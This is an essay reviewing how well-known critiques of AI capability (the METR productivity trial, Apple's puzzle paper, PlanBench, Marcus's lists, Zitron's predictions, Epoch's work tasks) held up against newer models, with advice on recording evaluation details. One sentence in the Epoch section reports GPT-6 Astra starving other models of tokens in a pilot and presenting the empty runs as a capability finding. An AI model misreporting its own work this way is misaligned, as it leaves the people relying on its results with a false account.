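People responded to four well-known findings by predicting that newer models would do better or by complaining about how the researchers tested the models. Later evidence has settled some of these disputes much better than others.

### Developers who were slower with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects. They had worked on those projects for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers who could use it mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent,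 and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers forecast −24%, while experts in economics and machine learning forecast −39% and −38%. The measured effect was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At +19%, a task that takes an hour without AI takes about 71 minutes with it. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

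Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and found evidence for five and against six. They rejected the use of weak models as an explanation because most developers had used the best ones then available. They could not rule out the set-up, since developers used few tokens and better elicitation might have made the models more reliable. Lack of practice seems a less likely explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the others, and there was no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours.

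Becker and colleagues had anticipated the remaining form of the defence, that the models tested were old. They wrote that their results did not rule out future models speeding up developers in the same setting. One of their five likely causes of the slowdown was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. A better model would produce more reliable output and might also cope better with the size of the projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. It would help less with another cause, the developers' own expertise, because someone who already knows where a bug is gains little from a tool that finds it.

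METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported an estimated change in task time of −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%.

METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

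Holding back tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. For all ten tasks, S is 20/56 − 1, or about −64%. If she submits only the eight short tasks, S is 16/16 − 1, or zero. The numbers are extreme, but one participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours without it.

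For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate how much time AI saved. The estimates are also harder to interpret because one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase".

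Even a cleaner second trial would not have shown that newer models caused the different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that repeated trials of the same treatment often disagree. If the effect of AI varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, a repeat of the 2025 study could have produced anything from −55% to +193% without any progress in AI. A change from +19% to −18% is well within that range, although medicine and economics may not be a good guide to software.

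METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November that avoided both difficulties. All the participants used AI, so nobody had to give it up, and each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. They had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

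The pilot is direct evidence that the choice of model can change how fast people work, but Fable and Opus are separate product lines, so the difference may reflect tier as well as age. It does not show how either group would have compared with people working without AI. It also used a single task, which has little in common with maintaining a large project the developer knows well.

The old-model reply to the 2025 trial is therefore probably right about the direction of the change, but the size of the change is still unknown. The reply has less bearing on the trial's other finding, that developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 39 percentage points. That error is a good reason to be cautious about METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. The median answer was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, and METR itself is sceptical that the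 effect is that large.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all only a few months old. Critics therefore focused mainly on the experimental set-up rather than the model versions.

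The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves n disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The player first moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and then the n − 1 disks on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves,

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

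Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Reasoning models began to break down at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy then fell to near zero. They also produced less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models broke down at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning. Marcus welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, and connected it to an argument about neural networks he had been making since 1999.

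*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the main reply, appeared within days. Lawsen says the model Claude Opus wrote most of it. It correctly objected that Apple had given models unsolvable versions of the River Crossing puzzle and counted every answer as a failure. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

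Lawsen's objection about length is only partly right. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, far above Apple's limit of 64,000, so no model could have passed, however well it reasoned. But a solution for 12 disks fits within the limit at about 41,000 tokens, and one for eight disks takes only about 2,550. Lawsen conceded that the breakdown came well before the limit and suggested that models cut long answers short even when they have room to finish. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

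Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper in response. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that models mostly failed at River Crossing from three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. They also reported that in Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that makes an illegal move that early has not run out of room or stopped to save space.

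A steady rate of random mistakes does not explain the pattern well either. A model that made one mistake every 40 moves on average would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle less than half the time (0.975³¹ ≈ 0.46), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed them. Mistakes seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues would not count this as an answer, because such programs are probably in the training data. On the use of tools, they drew a comparison with a student who objects to doing integration by hand because software can do it. Both sides have a point, but about different capabilities. Lawsen showed that the models can write a program that solves the puzzle,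 while Apple had tested whether they can carry out a long solution without error. Lawsen's result is more useful to someone who only needs the puzzle solved, and Apple's to someone who wants to know how far to trust a long chain of unaided reasoning.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections separately, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tried. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, to rule out length as the cause, and ran ten trials at each size. The model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often went back and forth without reaching a solution. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. Those large puzzles use a boat for four, which makes them easy despite their length. The hardest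 had four or five pairs and a boat for three. The set-up defence therefore holds for River Crossing with six or more pairs but does not explain the failures at eight disks.

Researchers have since studied the problem with later models. *LEAD* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi and another of Apple's puzzles, supplies the best strategy in the prompt and forbids tools, in order to separate errors in choosing a move from errors in keeping track of the board. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) used simplified versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and found that performance fell consistently once a solution took more than 25 moves. Planning tools helped only modestly, which counts against the view that tools are the whole answer.

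### Planning tests across generations

Critics have produced the best record of how a disputed finding fared over several generations of models. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University created PlanBench, a set of planning problems, in 2022 and has repeatedly tested new models on the same 600 of them. In these problems, called Blocksworld, a planner rearranges three to five blocks into a given pattern in two to 16 steps. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problems by changing the names, which does not affect software that works from the rules but seriously hinders a model that relies on familiar wording.

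*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the scores below, which are for prompts without a worked example. LRMs are "large reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1.

| Model | Released | Blocksworld problems solved (of 600) | Mystery Blocksworld problems solved (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 356 | 0 |
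| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 587 | 317 |

For the disguised problems, the old-model reply would have been wrong about every new model in the table for 16 months, until o1-preview did far better. Adding a worked example to the prompt did not change this, and the best score with one was GPT-4's 26. To check that o1-preview had not simply seen the disguise before, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced it with random strings, and the model still solved 224 problems.

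Kambhampati and his colleagues published these results within a week of o1-preview's release, and changed their conclusions. When GPT-4 was current, Kambhampati had written in Communications of the ACM that nothing about how language models learn or work suggested they could do "any type of principled reasoning". After testing o1-preview, he and his colleagues still held that ordinary language models retrieve answers approximately rather than plan. But they called o1's performance "a quantum improvement" and thought OpenAI seemed to have trained it to reason approximately. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) tried to explain the sources of these models' power as well as their limits.

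The researchers also had new doubts about o1-preview. It solved only 26 of 110 larger problems that took at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a complete but impossible plan for 54. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 94% of the problems in a second domain, Logistics, but 52% when the names were disguised. Cost was another concern, since 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. A conventional planning program solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost.

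Later models have overcome much of the difficulty with larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and validation software checked every plan. The strongest conventional planner solved 234 of the problems.

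| Model or planner | Standard problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues say that the latest models overturn the conclusion that language models cannot plan. Their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 also support what Kambhampati's group had found about models of that kind. In four of the eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a well-known puzzle behind the disguise in its reasoning, so memory may have helped. In the other four it never did, and it solved only seven fewer problems in total when they were disguised.

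A model's release date was a poor guide to its score. DeepSeek-R1 first came out about three months before GPT-4.1 but solved nearly eight times as many of the standard problems. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lead over its predecessors to training for problems that require reasoning. Critics would therefore have done better to reply "you should have tested a reasoning model" than "you should have tested a newer one", and they could have checked that claim in the same week.

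These results also weaken Apple's case that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. Several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts. This doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, because the number of steps is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, while the best conventional planner solved 22. Gemini's low score fits the difficulties Monti et al. found with that game.

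*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a more direct follow-up on PlanBench, tested current models three times on 50 problems from each of four PlanBench tasks. Puzzlingly, GPT-5.4 scored below older models. On Mystery Blocksworld it succeeded only 33.3% of the time, below o1-preview's score from 2024, while Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 97.0% of the time. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5.4 scored about 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini scored 76.6%.

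GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be so much worse at planning than GPT-5 mini, so the settings or the grading may be responsible for the gap. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge whether each plan matched a reference answer, though they describe language models as brittle judges. Valmeekam and colleagues had used a language model only to convert o1's plans into a standard format, and software then checked them. Until someone finds the cause, quoting only the 33.3% or only the 97.0% from the same table is selective. La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 translate problems into a formal language and pass them to a conventional planner. This method solved all the Mystery Blocksworld problems, as well as hard versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

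Some researchers still report weaknesses. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested models on individual parts of planning, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given situation, and found that with few exceptions they scored below 65%. Since this is a conference paper, the models were probably several months old when it appeared, so a defender could reasonably ask for a rerun. Concerns about computing requirements have held up better. The conventional planners that Corrêa and colleagues used run on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Language models still cannot guarantee that a plan is correct, although software can check it afterwards.

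### Health advice

The Oxford study of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ differs from the planning tests because the models did well on their own but people using them did badly. According to Axios, the wrong advice resulted mostly from how users asked their questions. Roose's objection that the models were old therefore also needs a reason to think that newer models better handle the questions people actually ask.

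A simple calculation shows what would have to improve. Suppose that a person reaches the right conclusion only if they mention the important symptoms, the model then gives the right answer, and they understand and accept it. With illustrative probabilities,

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38

A model that never made a medical mistake would raise this only to 0.42, because the other two steps stay the same. A model with the same medical knowledge, but whose follow-up questions brought out the important symptoms nine times in ten, would raise it to 0.57. Explaining its advice more clearly might also raise the last factor. A newer model could therefore improve on the Oxford result, but mainly by communicating better.

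OpenAI's figures on missing context and factual errors are relevant to the first two factors but not the third. The METR trial also gives reason not to assume that a capable model makes its users do better. Experienced developers in the trial were slower when they had AI tools, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone in preliminary tests, could often write the core of a solution to tasks from some of the same projects.

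To check, researchers would have to give members of the public the same medical scenarios and randomly assign each person an old or a new model, much as METR did in November. The version of GPT-4o that the Oxford participants used may be hard to obtain, but Meta lets anyone download Llama 3, so at least one of the original models is still available for comparison. The evidence from Roose and OpenAI includes no such test, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

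### Where the defence was right

The defence was clearly right about planning, though only from September 2024, and the type of model mattered more than its age. It is probably right about experienced developers, but METR's data are too weak to show by how much. In the dispute over Apple's paper, the age of the models was irrelevant at first. The objections to the set-up were correct for the impossible crossings and the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but wrong for the failures at eight disks. Whether the defence is right about health advice depends on how people and newer chatbots interact, which cannot be settled by testing the models alone.

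The original researchers were mostly right about the models they tested. The clear exception is Apple's results on unsolvable and overlong puzzles, which were invalid regardless of any later model. In the other cases, the dispute was about whether the finding applied to later models, and Becker and colleagues had said explicitly that theirs might not.

How quickly a dispute could be settled depended more on whether the test involved people than on how often new models were released. Software can check a plan in moments, so Kambhampati's group could report on o1-preview within a week. METR's second trial took about six months and produced estimates that METR does not trust, partly because AI tools had become so popular that developers would not work without them. The "wrong model" defence is therefore hardest to check for claims about what AI does for its users, which often matter most to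 people deciding whether to adopt it.

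## Do critics of AI shift the goalposts too?

Defenders of AI often accuse critics of shifting the goalposts, which means changing a standard after AI has met it. Kambhampati's group, by contrast, changed its conclusions after o1-preview succeeded on its planning tests. Critics can also conclude that all AI lacks an ability because one model does, or attribute a success to leaked test questions without checking whether any leaked. These moves can protect a critic's claim from evidence, just as the "wrong model" defence can protect a defender's.

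People also revise their tests and claims for good reasons. To distinguish these revisions from evasions, it helps to ask whether the speaker announced the change before seeing the result, and whether further results could prove the revised claim wrong. A defender who names a better model and predicts its score does well on both counts, and critics should meet the same standard.

### Gary Marcus's lists

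In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had completed badly. It gave five as the total of two trophies plus one more, and said that someone who grew up on Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the idea that a system can learn language from data alone, with nothing built in. He concluded that the idea had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model, though "so far" allowed for a different result later.

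That August, after OpenAI released GPT-3, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a second list in MIT Technology Review. In one example, the prompt described a thirsty person drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried 15 of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The following year, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* repeated the exercise with GPT-4.

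| Model | GPT-2's failures now answered correctly (of 9) | GPT-3's failures now answered correctly (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-3 (2022) | 5 to 7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9 | 6 |

The half mark was for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers. In the newer GPT-3's version, the lawyer still went to court in a bathing suit, but the text treated this as abnormal.

Alexander argued that if humans have some kind of intelligence that these models lack, none of Marcus's examples had captured it, because the next model got each one right within a year or two. He stressed that this did not make Marcus wrong, because someone could fix an obvious fault in ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, without bringing it any closer to real intelligence.

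In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the models still had general problems with physical, social and practical reasoning. He also denied having moved the goalposts. The standards were all in *Rebooting AI*, a book he and Davis had finished before they heard of GPT-2.

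If so, Marcus had announced his standards well in advance. His prediction about the next model was less risky. He said that he and Davis could find "lots of examples of failures" within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. He offered to bet on this, but Alexander declined because he expected the same. A forecast of how often GPT-4 would fail in each category might have shown how their views differed.

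One commenter on the GPT-4 results suggested that if some class of problems stays hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing. Models kept failing Kambhampati's disguised planning problems for 16 months, which is much stronger evidence than a list of individual mistakes.

### What the failures were evidence of

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the lists on different grounds. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he treats them as a test of whether the human capacity for language works like GPT-3, rather than as benchmarks on which Marcus and Davis must rest their case. A machine can match or exceed a person while working differently, just as an aeroplane can outfly a bird, so a model that passes has not settled Pinker's question. But if the failures were evidence that the mind doesn't work like GPT-3, that evidence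 must weaken when larger models of the same kind stop failing. Pinker says there is other evidence too.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander objected to judging all systems like GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the first few. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. Alexander estimated the brain's equivalent at 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. By that figure, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and GPT-3 a thousand times smaller. If GPT-3 reasoned better than GPT-2, he saw no reason to conclude that a still larger system would fail. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but the result suggests that a child can fail some of these questions and still grow up to answer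 them.

Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had described him as saying GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Alexander's post now says that they "provide evidence" for this. The correction matters because later models' successes can count against a claim supported by evidence, but not against one that has been proved.

Alexander then made some risky predictions of his own. He gave a 66% probability that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He was 97% confident that one would be significantly better than those of 2022 "by Gary Marcus' admission", so his opponent would judge whether that prediction came true.

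### Checking for leaks and lucky answers

Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong. This method hides any questions on which the new model does worse, and it can show an improvement where there is none. For example, a model that answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, at random, will fail about 50 of them. If the same model is retested on those 50, it will get about 25 right, so its score on them will appear to rise from zero to 50% even though the model hasn't changed. When Davis ran the full set of Technology Review questions on the newer GPT-3, he found that it had improved more modestly and did worse on some questions.

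The original list was selective too. Marcus and Davis disclosed that they had first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably, without recording how many. Their list therefore shows that GPT-3 could fail in these ways, but not how often it did.

The critics had an excuse for running so few tests. According to Marcus, OpenAI promised them access to GPT-3 in 2020 but never provided it, so they tried about 150 examples through someone else's account. He acknowledged that such tests can produce at best "a pretty good hunch". A company that keeps critics away from its model can hardly complain that they tested it too little, but the critics still have to limit their conclusions to what they could test.

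Marcus also suggested that OpenAI might have added his questions to its training data. Alexander had already tried a similar question alongside each prompt and found no sign that OpenAI had taught the model specific answers. After the GPT-4 results, a commenter rephrased a couple of the examples and GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the published articles contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied them would repeat the mistakes.

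These checks were small and informal, but they still put the burden on anyone who blames a leak to produce new questions of the same kind that the model fails. Valmeekam and colleagues did roughly that when they replaced the disguise in their planning problems with random strings, and the result was evidence against a leak. A critic who says "it must have been in the training data" and offers no evidence is making an ad hoc rescue, even if the suspicion turns out to be correct.

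### Ed Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and has a popular newsletter and podcast attacking the AI industry, has made much bolder predictions than Marcus. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed them in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). He says he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying whether they should be right or wrong, and then read the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misread and those that were impossible or nearly impossible to get wrong, and scored only those whose outcome was known.

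A Reddit user had unfairly marked one of these excluded predictions wrong, saying Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had actually predicted that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't count the prediction as correct either, because a company that is losing money has to do one or the other.

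He explains why by reference to the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting. For each prediction it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A correct forecast made with 99.9% confidence scores 0.000001, and a wrong one scores about 0.998. Averaging in hundreds of near-certainties would therefore make a few terrible forecasts look harmless.

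Luu concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything". Zitron had called Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. In *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, Tsai (2026) quotes two more predictions from Luu's list. Zitron thought the coding company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also said the AI bubble would pop "no later than Q2 2026".

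The review has weaknesses. ChatGPT chose the candidates, Luu alone scored them, and he plainly dislikes Zitron's style. He expects the post to contain errors, and has corrected one that a reader found. Zitron gave no numerical probabilities, so Luu had to infer from Zitron's language that he was nearly certain. But Luu has been just as hard on optimists. In *Futurist predictions*, he took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He found that Ray Kurzweil, who expects extremely rapid progress, got 7% of a set of predictions right, although people credit him with 86% on the same set.

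Zitron's statements about progress are more relevant here than forecasts about company valuations, which are weak evidence of what models can do. According to Luu, he said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve further for fundamental reasons. In December 2024 he described generative AI products as "trapped in amber for over a year", although three months earlier o1-preview had done much better than previous models on the disguised planning problems. In January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year before. Luu concedes that people speak loosely and that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026. But believing that nothing has changed is convenient for critics, because they can then count every old failure against every new model without testing it.

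The predictions Luu found to be wrong run up to November 2025. After that, as Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* points out, most of the predictions Luu saw either could not be refuted or were not yet due. Luu quotes Zitron as saying that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and that he would rather set out what would happen when the bubble bursts. Defining the event in advance makes the prediction easier to test, but dropping the date more than offsets that improvement. An undated crash can always be said to be on its way, and some of Zitron's fans already say that he is early rather than wrong.

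His broader case may still hold. A commenter whom Tsai quotes thinks Zitron is right that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to earn enough to meet their commitments, and that many managers push AI on their staff without understanding it. Better models alone would not refute either point.

### Do sceptics face a double standard?

Zitron thinks AI sceptics are held to a stricter standard than optimists. In a 2025 edition of his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, he wrote that sceptics constantly have to prove themselves, and that people treat every "but what about?" as if it defeated the whole argument. He complained that nobody objects when optimists take a speculative scenario such as *AI 2027* seriously enough to write a New York Times feature about it, and that optimists also get invitations to panels and access to executives.

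He has a point about the optimists' record. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars each time and says he got no reply. *2025 in AI predictions* lists other misses, including a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Musk and Zitron have both moved their dates, but their earlier predictions were still wrong.

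Critics of AI may get lenient treatment too, as optimists do. Pixel Envy criticises Vanity Fair for a soft interview in which Zitron faced a single question about his wrong predictions and replied that he had learned a lot in two years.

Zitron also argues that when an enthusiast asks sceptics to "define what would impress you", answering "isn't your job", because sceptics are the customers. That is fair for someone who has only decided not to buy. But in the same piece he wrote that AI agents "don't work at all", and anyone who makes a claim about agents in general should say what would count against it. His evidence was Salesforce research in which agents succeeded on about 58% of single-step tasks and 35% of longer ones. Those are poor results for a product that companies advertise as autonomous, but they come from one company's tests and do not show that agents never work. Elsewhere he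 sensibly advises readers to make enthusiasts agree to a date and then "call them on that date". He had met that standard himself when he named the second quarter of 2026.

### When a test deserves to be replaced

The "AI effect" is people's tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in 1997 but could not even play draughts.

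People who stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence after Deep Blue won had a good reason. Deep Blue lacked the wider abilities that chess was supposed to require, and anyone could confirm this without looking at the chess result. If their only reason had been that a computer had won, they would have been redefining the test to exclude a counterexample, as Flew's Scot did with MacSporran. Alexander noted that by 2022 some AI systems could both play chess and write poetry, yet even to him this still seemed like a clever parlour trick. Versatility had been the obvious next standard, but few people had committed to it beforehand.

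Epoch AI has examined how well benchmarks stand in for real work, using tasks from its own office. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that a high score may mislead because developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, the tasks tend to be easy to grade, and many benchmarks compare new models with old ones instead of with people. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues say the staff would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

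GPT-6 Astra made a mistake familiar from disputes about AI when it was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as a finding about what the models could do. A defender of those models would have been right to blame the set-up.

In November, Hong tested newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. Someone who relied on the index to choose between them for this kind of work would have missed a large difference. Such differences arise partly because a single number combines different strengths. According to Lee, in *GPT-6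 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points below it on software engineering.

Critics can therefore fairly say that a benchmark record does not show that a model can do somebody's job. Epoch's study also includes an example of replacing a test honestly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. It explained this openly, credited the model with the success and began using AI for part of that step in its daily work. But even an honest removal can make a model seem to have got worse when readers compare its average scores before and after. If 11 tasks average 65% and a twelfth scores 100%, dropping the twelfth lowers the average from about 68% to 65%.

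A different model won on another test of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, on which GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Both tests were made to resemble real work, and there are sensible arguments for each. A critic of Astra could cite Epoch's tasks and an admirer could cite GDPx, but neither choice would mean much unless they had made it before the scores came out.

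## What should a study record about the model it tested?

Readers can compare Astra's results on Epoch's tasks and on GDPx because both teams named the model they tested. Many papers give so little detail that nobody can tell whether the "wrong model" defence applies to them. A usable record has nine parts:

| What to record | Example | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | How old the model was, and whether anyone can still run it |
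| Test dates | 3 to 14 March 2026 | Which better models were available at the time |
| Access and tier | The free chatbot | Whether the researchers could have used a stronger model, and whether the public uses this one |
| Reasoning setting | High | Whether the model had a chance to work through the problem |
| Tools | Web search off | Whether it could look things up |
| Harness | Claude Code, with its version number | Whether the surrounding software held it back |
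| Prompts | The full text | Whether the instructions were clear |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7 | How much randomness the settings allowed |
| Number of runs | Five per case | Whether the result could be luck |

A study should record the snapshot's full name because a short name can cover several models. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, point out that a chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" might have been running a snapshot from May, August or November 2024, without showing the user which. Recording the test dates helps narrow down which snapshot was used.

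Another reason to record how researchers accessed the model is that earlier questions in a chatbot conversation influence later answers. Through an API, a connection that lets programs send requests to a model, each request is independent unless the researcher includes earlier exchanges. Pasting 50 unrelated medical cases into one ChatGPT conversation is therefore a different test from sending 50 separate requests. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which a model gave substantially different answers when asked to "determine" rather than "calculate" a category for a liver scan.

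Researchers who ask the same question several times also need to explain how they combined the answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of diagnosing a case correctly on each attempt, and the researchers make five attempts. If they count only the first answer, the model's expected score on such cases is 40%. If they require at least three correct answers out of five, it is 32%. If one correct answer is enough, it is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵).

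### What papers leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often papers include some of these details, using the quarter of their collection whose full text they could read.

| Detail | Share of papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on (papers on reasoning models) | 21.2% |
| Test date | 18.4% |
| Tool use (papers on models that can use tools) | 5.6% |
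| Every set-up detail that applies | 1.2% |

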